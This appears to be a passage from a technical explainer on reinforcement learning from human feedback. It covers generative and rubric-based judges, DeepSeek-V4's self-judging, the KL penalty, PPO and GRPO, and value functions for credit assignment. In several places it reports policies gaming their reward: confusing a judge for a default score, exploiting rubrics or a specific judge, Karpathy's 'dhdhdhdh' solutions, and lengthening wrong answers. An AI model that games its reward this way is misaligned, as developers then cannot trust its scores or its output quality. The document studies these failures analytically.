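Eight responses make 28 pairs, and a consistent ranking gives rewards of 0.7, 0.6 and so on down to 0. This guarantees some variance in the reward, without which a policy learns slowly. But the gap between neighboring responses is always 0.1, whether one is far better than the other or barely better. If all eight are equally good, the differences in reward are just noise.

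Their second method compares each response with a fixed set of "anchor" responses from a reference policy. The gap between two responses' rewards depends on how many anchors rank between them, so it partly reflects how much better one response is than the other. The anchors have to come from a fixed model because, if they improved along with the policy, the same response would receive a lower and lower reward.

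Judges sometimes return no usable verdict. In that case, *Writer-R1* (2026) assigns a default reward of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A poor text could receive less than that, so a policy might get a higher reward by confusing the judge. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives every response in the group the same reward if a comparison keeps failing. This removes the incentive, but the policy learns nothing about quality from that group.

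### DeepSeek-V4's reward design

DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as maths, coding and instruction following, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. It then combined more than ten of these specialists into one model through on-policy distillation. Simple rules and test cases supplied the reward where possible. For the remaining tasks, DeepSeek prepared training data with rubrics and had the policy evaluate the responses, instead of using separate reward models as it had for DeepSeek-R1. It also applied reinforcement learning to the judging, so the same weights learned both to answer and to assess answers.

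DeepSeek says the new design lets the policy's reasoning ability carry over to its judging, produces "highly robust" scores, and improves the model's performance with only a minimal set of human annotations. *DeepSeek-V4* gives no figures for any of these gains. It doesn't state how many annotations DeepSeek collected, how often the judge agrees with people, how well a scalar model would have done in its place, or what the judge was rewarded for. The finished model's benchmark scores can't show how much the new design helped, because DeepSeek changed the architecture and other parts of the training at the same time. Better evidence comes from smaller experiments, most of which use a judge separate from the policy.

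### Rankings compared with scalar scores

Wang and colleagues trained their reward models on the 40,500 human preferences in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, then used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO. These are the results with 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before it answers:

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MATH-500 |
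|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 |
| Generative model, probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 |
| Generative model, ranking within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 |
| Generative model, ranking against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 |
| The same with eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 |

Switching from probabilities to rankings raised scores by about three points on AlpacaEval 2 and by five or more on MATH-500. This is the cleanest result because the judge stays the same and only the conversion to a reward changes.

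The comparison with the scalar model is harder to interpret. The generative model was also trained on the annotators' written reasons, while the scalar model was trained only on their choices, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. Some may also come from ranking, which doesn't require a written judgment. The comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't include a scalar model whose scores were converted to ranks.

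### Rubrics, writing and instruction following

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, tested rubrics without human preference labels. GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each of 13,000 prompts before training. During training, a Qwen model marked each criterion as met, partly met or not met, and separately gave the response an overall score. Small programs checked exact requirements such as word limits.

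One controlled experiment compared different rewards by training a 7-billion-parameter policy with each, on the same prompts and for the same number of steps. IFEval measures whether responses follow checkable instructions, and WritingBench measures writing quality.

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Scalar model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
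| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and programs | 69.2 | 59.3 |

Training with the scalar model made the policy write about as well as training with the rubric did, but slightly lowered its ability to follow instructions. The scalar model was an already trained model from Liu and colleagues' Skywork series, built on Llama, while the policy was built on Qwen. Malik and colleagues found that such mismatches between base models often make training less effective, so a scalar model built for this policy might have done better.

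Weng and colleagues report that Rubicon-Preview, a model another team trained with rubrics, improved on open-ended tasks but became worse at following instructions. They caution that this was not a controlled comparison. In their own experiment, the rubric alone raised the score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, by 7.6 points, so rubrics don't inevitably cause the loss. It probably depends on whether the criteria include the instructions in the prompt.

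A rubric can make a judge less accurate. On RewardBench 2, the judge in Weng and colleagues' experiments scored 77.0 with the rubric alone and 80.0 when it gave only an overall score. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop. A GPT-4o judge picked the better response in 55.6% of JudgeBench pairs without a rubric. With rubrics that a model had written from the prompt alone, it did so in only 42.9%, which is worse than guessing.

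Showing the rubric writer eight sample responses raised accuracy to 66.8%. If more than two of the samples met a criterion, Shen and colleagues then split it into narrower ones. They removed duplicates and criteria that favoured a weaker model's responses over a stronger model's, and gave less weight to criteria that largely measured the same thing. Accuracy rose to 73.3%.

### Training a model to write rubrics

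Researchers can also use human comparisons to train the rubric writer. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 pairs of long research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. Three experts judged each pair, and the majority decided which report was better.

1. A model reads the research question and writes a weighted rubric, without seeing either report.
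2. A judge scores both reports on each criterion.
3. The rubric writer earns +1 if the experts' preferred report gets the higher total, and −1 otherwise.
4. It loses a further point if the rubric is in the wrong format, and a language model's opinion of the rubric provides an additional, secondary reward.

The human choice acts as an automatic check, so the method turns a task without a correct answer into one with a verifiable reward.

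| Rubric | Agreement with experts | Research agent's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| Written by GPT-5 for each question | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| Written by a model fine-tuned on GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% | 43.4 |
| Written by the model trained on expert choices | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The agent scored 41.8 before training. A five-point gain in agreement over GPT-5's rubrics therefore came with a much larger difference in the trained agent's score, although language models rather than people graded its reports.

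The experts agreed with each other on 71.4% of comparisons, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit for the rubric writer. The real limit could be much higher, as with InstructGPT's labellers. If every pair were equally hard, a perfect judge would match the majority of three experts about 92% of the time.

### How much human judgment remains

People still contribute to most of these systems, but at different points. Wang and colleagues needed tens of thousands of human comparisons to train the judge. Lv and colleagues collected expert judgments once, and their model can then write rubrics for new questions without further human help. In Weng and colleagues' system, one model writes the criteria, another applies them and a third grades the writing afterwards. The only human raters were three non-experts who took part in a small check of the results.

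At that point, human judgment enters mainly through what the models learned earlier, and finding out how well that transfers to a new task requires asking people. The problem is worse if the same judge is used for training and evaluation. In the *MatrixReward* experiments, Shen and colleagues used one Qwen model both to provide training rewards and to grade the results on all four benchmarks. Higher scores could partly mean that the policy had learned to produce answers that particular model rates highly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of how policies exploit rubrics, uses different models for training and evaluation.

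Another approach keeps large-scale human feedback and adds rubrics for what it misses. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a scalar model on about 5 million human votes comparing images. Its scores reflected general taste well but often failed to account for whether an image contained everything the prompt asked for. Training the image generator on this reward alone eventually made its images worse.

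One added checklist covered requested content, and another covered unwanted additions. Further questions checked for known exploits, such as unrequested garbled text. A detected exploit cancelled any positive reward from the scalar model, but avoiding one earned nothing, so the policy couldn't collect reward just by satisfying the detector. In blind votes by real users, the trained version of the image model FLUX.2-dev scored 69 rating points higher than the original, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons.

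### Should a policy judge itself?

The best argument for DeepSeek's approach is that the judge improves along with the policy. A separate reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from the reward model's training data, and a small one may be unable to assess the strongest answers. A policy that judges itself can use all its own knowledge and reasoning. It may also recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one, as people often do. Because the policy and the judge share one set of weights, the developer doesn't have to train and maintain a second model.

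The main objection is that a model judging its own summaries can miss the mistakes it made when writing them. Suppose the policy misreads the beach post as describing a date with the man's partner of three years. It writes summary B, fails to detect the error when judging it, and gives it 0.5 instead of 0.1. If all its summaries contain the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. Models also tend to favor their own style of writing, as GPT-4 did when it labelled comparisons.

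The judge's standard also changes during training, a problem Wang and colleagues avoided by fixing their anchors. An equal rise in scores for every response does no harm, because the baseline rises by the same amount. But if scores rise only for the kind of response the policy already tends to produce, each update can strengthen the next.

A separate judge doesn't solve all of this. It can have the same blind spots as the policy if it learned from similar data, and policies have exploited separate judges too, as in Karpathy's story of the "dhdhdhdh" solutions. Correction from outside the model matters most. Human annotations can provide it if they cover the cases where the judge is likely to drift, so the missing details about DeepSeek's "minimal set" are important. A direct test would be to train the same policy twice, once with itself as the judge and once with a frozen copy, and have people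 compare the results.

### What each score costs

A scalar model reads the prompt and response once and writes nothing. A judge also has to read instructions or a rubric and write its verdict, and rankings require it to read each response several times. Shen and colleagues measured the cost of different ways of judging eight responses to a prompt:

| Method | Calls | Tokens per call | Tokens per response | Average on four benchmarks |
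|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each response | 8 | 1,070 | 1,070 | 56.1 |
| Compare each pair overall | 28 | 2,676 | 9,400 | 61.8 |
| Compare each pair on all criteria in one call | 28 | 2,408 | 8,400 | 62.2 |
| Compare each pair on each criterion separately | 112 | 2,321 | 32,500 | 63.0 |

The experiments didn't include a scalar model, but one of the same size would need somewhat fewer than 1,070 tokens per response. Ranking therefore uses roughly nine times as many tokens as a scalar score, and judging each criterion separately uses about thirty times as many. Comparing pairs brought most of the improvement, while separate calls for each criterion added less than a point for nearly four times the tokens. Anchors don't necessarily reduce the number of calls. Eight responses and eight anchors require 64 comparisons, and using eight anchors takes fewer calls than ranking all pairs only if there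 are more than 17 responses.

A larger judge also needs more computation. The largest version of DeepSeek-V4 uses 49 billion parameters for each token, about six times as many as an 8-billion-parameter scalar model. If it reads 1,000 tokens and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, one score takes about twelve times as much computation as the scalar model needs to score the same 1,000 tokens. It also takes longer, because the judge writes its tokens one after another.

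Judging can therefore require more hardware than training. Lv and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train their research agent and another 192 to run the judge. Weng and colleagues used 16 for training and 16 for judging. They reduced the judge's computation by turning off its reasoning for criteria with low weights, and avoided some of the delay by judging finished responses while the policy was still writing others.

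## Training the policy against the reward model

The policy now has a source of reward, either a scalar score or a judge's verdict turned into a number. Because that number may be wrong for unfamiliar responses, the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a fixed model, the reference policy:

J = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and the average is over responses generated by the policy π. The reference policy π_ref is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The developer chooses β, the weight on the penalty.

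### What the penalty measures

The KL divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to the same responses:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is the log of the policy's probability for a response minus the log of the reference model's, averaged over the policy's own responses. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

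Suppose the reference policy writes only three summaries of the beach post: a vague one with probability 0.5, a plain one with probability 0.3 and a detailed one with probability 0.2. A policy that always writes the detailed summary has a KL divergence from the reference of log(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats. In the other direction, the divergence is infinite, because the reference sometimes writes summaries that this policy never would. The penalty is therefore fairly small when the policy stops writing old responses, but large when it writes responses that the reference would hardly ever write.

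Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, and it encourages the policy to keep exploring instead of settling on one kind of summary. Splitting the logarithm separates the two effects:

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · (entropy of π) + β · E[ log π_ref(y | x) ]

Entropy is high when a policy spreads its probability over many responses, so the first term rewards variety. The second rewards text that the reference finds likely. (Whether the penalty also prevents overoptimisation is a question for a later section.)

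In three of their runs with the same reward model, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.07 and then 0.05 raised the final KL divergence from 3.8 to 9.4 and then 19.0 nats. Their main 1.3-billion-parameter policy, also trained with a β of 0.05, ended up 18 nats from its reference. Its typical summary was therefore about 66 million (e¹⁸) times as probable under the policy as under the reference, though over 45 tokens that is only about 1.5 times per token. The penalty for those 18 nats was 0.9 points of reward. When two summaries differ by that much, the reward model predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring one 71% of the time.

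### The ideal policy

The objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, leaving x out of the notation, it is

J = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Because r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the score can move inside the logarithm:

J = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) ) )

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't add up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

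π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)

The objective then becomes

J = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. This ideal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the vague, plain and detailed summaries score 0, 1 and 2. With a β of 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and the products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each product by their sum, 2.79, gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

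| β | Vague | Plain | Detailed | Average score | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.61 |

With a β of 1, the ideal policy's objective is 1.35 − 0.32, or 1.03. Always writing the detailed summary would give 2 − 1.61, or 0.39, which is worse than leaving the reference policy unchanged.

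The formula also shows why the supervised stage matters. Reinforcement learning reweights what the reference policy can already write, so a response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero. In practice, a language model gives almost any text a tiny probability, but training that samples a million responses is very unlikely to include one that the model would write once in a billion attempts. Supervised fine-tuning therefore has to make good responses common enough to be sampled during reinforcement learning.

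Both stages minimise a KL divergence, but in opposite directions, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10*. Supervised fine-tuning averages over the demonstrations, so assigning low probability to any of them raises the loss, and the model has to cover them all. Penalised reinforcement learning averages over the policy's own responses, so only the responses it generates affect the loss, and it can concentrate on a few good answers.

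### Why developers can't compute it directly

Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible responses of 40 tokens. Even sampling the first token with the right probabilities would require summing over all the ways the response could continue.

A developer could avoid the sum by drawing many responses from the reference policy and picking one at random, with weights of e^(score/β). For the three summaries, a few dozen draws would be enough. But the summaries typical of a policy 18 nats away turn up roughly once in 66 million draws from the reference, so this would be hopelessly slow. Training solves the problem gradually, since each small improvement makes the next good response easier to sample. (DPO, covered in a later section, uses the same formula in reverse to train without a separate reward model.)

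### One training iteration

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. Like Stiennon and colleagues, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm OpenAI had earlier used to master the video game Dota 2. One iteration goes as follows.

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the program stores the probability of every token it sampled. InstructGPT's batches contained 512 responses.
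2. The reward model scores each finished response. Lambert recommends a fixed penalty for responses that run into the length limit, because reward models score unfinished text unpredictably.
3. The reference policy reads the same responses and calculates how probable it would have made each token. The program subtracts β times the difference in log probability from the reward.
4. A fourth model, the value function, predicts the reward still to come at each point in the response. Comparing its predictions with the outcome gives each token an advantage. (The next section explains how this spreads the credit.)
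5. The optimiser changes the policy to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, within limits. It also trains the value function to make better predictions.

Suppose the policy writes a detailed summary that scores 2.0, and the summary's total log probability is 12 nats higher under the policy than under the reference. With a β of 0.05, the penalty is 0.6, leaving a reward of 1.4. If the value function's estimate for this post was 1.0, the summary as a whole has an advantage of +0.4.

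This procedure moves the policy towards the ideal one without calculating Z. In the example with three summaries, the policy starts identical to the reference, so there is no penalty. The average reward is 0.7, and the advantages are −0.7, +0.3 and +1.3. As the detailed summary becomes more probable, its penalty grows. Under the ideal policy for a β of 1, the scores of 0, 1 and 2 minus their penalties of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97 all equal 1.03, so every advantage is zero and the policy stops changing.

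### The clipped update

Generating responses is slow, so developers want more than one update from each batch. After the first update, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy sampled it:

ρ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

For each token, it then maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

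where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the two limits with the nearest limit. Ouyang and colleagues set ε to 0.2. At the first update ρ is 1, and the gradient is A · ∇ log π, the same as in the basic rule.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is positive, updates raise its probability until it passes 0.24, where the objective becomes flat and the token has no further effect. If its advantage is negative, updates lower the probability until it falls below 0.16. Because the formula takes a minimum, clipping never blocks a correction. For example, if updates for other tokens have lowered this token's probability to 0.10 despite a positive advantage, the objective still raises it at full strength.

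Ouyang and colleagues split each batch into eight parts and used each part for one update, while Stiennon and colleagues went through every batch four times. Clipping limits how far a single batch can move the policy, but InstructGPT was trained on 500 batches (256,000 responses in total), and small changes can add up over that many batches. Only the KL penalty depends on the policy's total distance from its starting point.

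### Four models in memory

| Model | Job | Changes during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Yes |
| Reference policy | Supplies the probabilities for the penalty | No |
| Reward model | Scores finished responses | No |
| Value function | Predicts the reward still to come | Yes |

For the largest InstructGPT model, the policy and the reference had 175 billion parameters each, and the reward model and value function had 6 billion each, for a total of 362 billion. The policy and value function need extra memory for the optimiser because they are updated during training.

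Stiennon and colleagues found that the policy earned clearly more reward when the value function had its own network. In a shared network, early updates to the value function could damage what the policy had learned in pretraining. Separate networks also let them start the value function as a copy of the reward model, which already predicted scores for whole summaries. Training their 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days.

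### Comparing responses to the same prompt

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, replaces the value function with the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The four summaries of the beach post scored 8, 7, 6.5 and 6.5. The scores have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.61, so the advantages are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The clipped update stays the same, but the standard version of GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

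Lambert gives two reasons for the switch. GRPO saves the memory that another model would take up, and it avoids training a value function from a language model, which has no established best practices. However, GRPO requires the policy to generate more responses to each prompt, and it gives every token in a response the same advantage.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose the policy makes 16 attempts at a problem with a pass-or-fail reward. If eight pass, the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one passes, that attempt gets +3.87 and the failures get −0.26 each. The Dr. GRPO variant leaves out the division, which gives ±0.5 in the first case and +0.94 and −0.06 in the second. Dividing therefore gives more weight to a rare success, but also to a rare failure on an easy problem or to one mistake by the checker.

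Response length can distort the update too. GRPO usually averages the loss over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses. If two wrong answers have the same negative advantage but one is twice as long, each token in the longer one is penalized half as much. The policy may then learn to make its wrong answers longer. Dividing each response's summed loss by a fixed number of tokens, rather than by its own length, removes this difference.

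### Did it beat imitation alone?

In the summarising experiments, human labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The labellers agreed with each other, and with the researchers, about 73% of the time, and this level of disagreement pulls preference rates towards 50%.

The labellers also preferred longer summaries, and the policies had learned to write them. Stiennon and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a logistic regression that predicted each choice from the two models being compared and the ratio of their summaries' lengths, then setting the lengths equal. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, length explained about a third of the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised learning. After the correction, the larger policy still beat the reference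 summaries about 65% of the time. It also received the top mark for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the references.

The comparison with imitation would have been fairer if the same effort had gone into demonstrations. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, while the reward model learned from thousands of hours of work by trained labellers. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't afford to collect high-quality demonstrations on the same scale. Some of the policy's advantage may therefore come from better human data.

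### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues applied the same procedure to a general assistant, using a separate set of prompts for each stage.

| Stage | Training prompts | Source of the prompts | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | Mostly labellers | A demonstration for each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | Mostly customers | A ranking of four to nine responses |
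| PPO | 31,144 | Customers | Nothing |

The last stage used each prompt about eight times.

Labellers preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of a 175-billion-parameter supervised baseline 73.4% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Adding more examples to imitate didn't produce the same gain. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, and the resulting models won 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons with the same baseline. Most of those examples were tasks with easily checked answers, such as classification, whereas customers mainly wanted help with writing and brainstorming.

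As with the summaries, the trained policy benefited from human rankings that the supervised baseline never used. The experiment is good evidence that adding the second stage improved the assistant, but weaker evidence that labellers' time is better spent on comparisons than on demonstrations. Both projects also started reinforcement learning from a supervised model, so their results don't show how well reinforcement learning would have worked alone.

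The whole procedure took far less computation than pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning stage took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

### Mixing in pretraining

Reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse at some things GPT-3 could do, including reading comprehension and translating from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they added ordinary next-token prediction on GPT-3's pretraining text to the objective:

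J = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E[ log π(pretraining text) ]

The new term adds a supervised loss to the reinforcement learning loop. Training used a weight of γ = 27.8 for this term and eight pretraining examples for every response the policy wrote. This reduced the drops in performance on all the affected benchmarks, and the model even surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. It still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Adding the term hardly changed labellers' preferences.

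Increasing β worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably, and the scores on the two reading tests never fully recovered. This is probably because the penalty compares the policy with the reference only on responses to the training prompts. Few of those prompts resemble a reading test, so the policy can get worse at such tests without increasing the penalty much.

### What remains in 2025 and 2026

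The stages still come in the same order, but the amount of data used in each has changed. Tülu 3, an open recipe described by Lambert, uses about a million mostly synthetic examples for supervised fine-tuning, a million preference pairs, and then 10,000 prompts whose answers are checked automatically. By 2026 many developers, including DeepSeek, were merging specialist models through on-policy distillation. Moonshot AI combined nine specialists in Kimi K3, and NVIDIA combined more than ten in Nemotron 3 Ultra.

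The KL penalty has become less common. The first project to use RLHF on language models adjusted β automatically, raising it by up to 2% per step when the policy was too far from the reference and lowering it when the policy was too close. Later developers mostly chose a small fixed value, such as 0.05. Many who train reasoning models with automatic checks have dropped the penalty. According to Lambert, GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 don't use one. When his team trained agents to work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team left it out of the final recipe.

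They can do without the penalty partly because policies exploit automatic checks much less than they exploit reward models. Training on the policy's own responses also tends to keep the policy close to its starting point, even without an explicit penalty. Lambert cites a 2025 experiment on visual navigation that trained models on directions such as "north" and "east", then tested them on "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy with the new directions from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. Neither reason makes a learned reward more reliable on unfamiliar responses, so the case for a penalty remains strongest in RLHF.

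Many developers have also replaced PPO's value function with group comparisons. A developer who uses GRPO with an automatic check and no KL penalty needs only one of the four models, the policy. InstructGPT's pretraining term has mostly disappeared. Lambert counts it among the supports that developers add to stabilise one system and remove in the next.

Several forms of clipping are still used because it has become harder to keep the policy close to the version that generated its training data. Developers often generate responses on one set of processors while updating the policy on another, so the responses may come from a version several updates old. Even with identical weights, the generation and training software can give the same token slightly different probabilities. These errors build up in long tasks. In Lambert's terminal experiments, training was stable with fewer than five turns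 per task and became less stable beyond ten.

PPO's token-by-token clipping can make such problems worse. A rare but important token, such as the start of a useful reasoning step, may quickly pass the limit and stop contributing to the update. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) therefore calculates one ratio for the whole response, using the average change in its tokens' log probabilities. CISPO limits the weight on each token's gradient but never sets it to zero. Other recent methods ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the generating and training systems, so that a numerical mismatch can't drive the update.

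## Assigning credit to the parts of a response

When a summary of the beach post gets a high score for mentioning the first real date, the update also reinforces a clumsy phrase elsewhere in the summary. This error averages out over many samples because the clumsy phrase also appears in bad summaries, but long responses need many samples. A denser reward signal could reduce the number needed, provided it credits the right tokens.

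### Graded scores and dense rewards

People sometimes call a learned reward dense when they mean that it is graded. In the 2017 experiments, the reward was both. The reward model scored every step, so an Atari policy received a reward 15 times per second of play. A reward model for language usually gives the finished response a single score, so the reward is graded but still sparse in time.

| Reward | Possible values | When it arrives |
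|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail check | 0 or 1 | Once, at the end |
| Reward model for summaries | Any number | Once, at the end |
| Reward model in the 2017 experiments | Any number | At every step |
| Process reward model (described below) | Usually a probability | After each step of reasoning |

A developer could read a language reward model's output after every token, but standard training never uses those partial scores. Nikulkov (2026) tested whether they are informative in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* by showing reward models only the first half of each response in a pair. Models with up to 8 billion parameters picked the better response 48–52% of the time, no better than guessing. With whole responses, the same models were right 84–93% of the time.

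### What a value function adds

A value function predicts the final score from the text so far. Suppose a response of four tokens earns a score of 1.0, and the value function predicted 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7 before each token. Leaving out the KL penalty, the one-step advantage of a token is the change in the prediction:

δₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

After the last token, the actual score replaces the prediction. The four advantages are +0.1, −0.3, +0.5 and +0.3. They add up to 0.6, the gap between the final score and the first prediction. With an average score of 0.4 as the baseline instead of a value function, all four tokens get +0.6, including the second, after which a good ending looked much less likely.

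PPO usually mixes the two approaches through generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The developer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, to set how much of what happened later counts towards a token's advantage.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the token | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Advantage with λ = 0 | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
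| Advantage with λ = 0.5 | +0.11 | +0.03 | +0.65 | +0.3 |
| Advantage with λ = 1 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| No value function | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

With λ = 1, each advantage is the final score minus the prediction made before the token. A wrong prediction doesn't bias the policy gradient, because it acts only as a baseline. But the advantages have high variance, because each one depends on all the tokens sampled later. The second token gets +0.5 because the third and fourth happened to raise the score, and it would take many more samples to find out that the second token usually lowers it.

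With λ = 0, randomness in later tokens doesn't affect a token's advantage, but the advantage is only as accurate as the value function. If the value function wrongly predicts 0.6 instead of 0.2 after the second token, that token gets +0.1 instead of −0.3. It gets the same wrong credit in every sample, so more samples don't remove this error, which is called bias.

### Why many systems drop the value function

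Language makes accurate predictions difficult. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the value function must account for both what earns a reward and how the policy is likely to continue from any half-written text. Each attempt gives it only one result to learn from, so training pulls the predictions at every point in that attempt towards the same number, however much progress the policy had made by then.

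In experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, PPO with an ordinary value function reached 17.3% on the AIME 2025 competition problems when λ was 0.99. With λ = 0, it reached only 11.5%, little better than the model's 9.5% before training. GRPO, which has no value function, reached 19.0%.

If developers can trust a value function only when λ is close to 1, it does little more than supply a baseline, which other responses to the same prompt can provide with less computation. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) gives the formula for one such method, RLOO, which sets each response's baseline to the average score of the others. Of the four summaries that scored 8, 7, 6.5 and 6.5, the best has a baseline of 6.67 and an advantage of +1.33. Lafuente-Mercado concludes that value functions aren't strictly necessary, since methods without them already compete well, whether the rewards are learned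 or come from automatic checks.

### Better predictions from the same scores

Nikulkov's method, published in April 2026, trains the reward model so that its partial scores act as values. It adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. One pulls the score after each token towards the response's final score, and the other towards the score after the next token. These terms adjust only the earlier score in each pair, so they don't pull the final scores away from people's judgments.

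The mean is the number with the smallest average squared error. If summaries that open with "Going" score 6 half the time and 8 the other half, the partial score after "Going" should settle at 7, which is what a value function would predict. The two added terms have the same form as the two standard losses for training a value function.

For a 32-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on half-finished responses rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on whole responses stayed almost the same (93.5% and 93.6%). Accuracy on half-finished responses rose much less for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 52.3% to 57.6%. In one example, a response lists the first Fibonacci numbers but writes 10 instead of 8. The partial score falls sharply at the 10, then recovers somewhat because the later numbers are right.

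In PPO, one frozen model could then serve as both the reward model and the value function, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. The policies didn't get better. When the value function had a small trainable addition, an AI judge preferred the new policy in 33.7% of comparisons and the ordinary PPO policy in 34.3%. The reward still came only at the last token, so Nikulkov didn't test the partial scores as a dense reward.

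Manvi and colleagues (November 2026) kept the ordinary reward but gave the value function more information. The policy makes 32 attempts at a problem, and the value function evaluates a partial attempt with the other attempts and their results in its context. If a quarter of those other attempts succeeded, the prediction should start near 0.25, then fall if the partial attempt begins to resemble the failures. The policy never receives this extra information. Only training uses the value function, so the other attempts don't need to be available afterwards.

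The value function's context has to exclude the attempt being judged. Otherwise the value function could read the result there and predict it perfectly at every token, which would make every advantage zero. Manvi and colleagues confirmed this by training a model with the attempt in its context. Its loss fell to zero, and its predictions were uncorrelated with those of the working version.

To measure accuracy, they stopped attempts at various points and had the policy finish each one eight times. In the middle third of an attempt, where prediction is hardest, the squared error fell from 0.29 to 0.12. The value function's loss fell in proportion to k^−0.16, where k is the number of attempts in the context, so doubling k cuts the loss by about 10%.

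The more accurate value function made little difference at λ = 0.99, where the policy scored 16.6% on AIME 2025. At λ = 0, the policy scored 29.3%, ten points more than GRPO. On AMC 2023, an easier competition, the scores were 70.3% and 58.1%.

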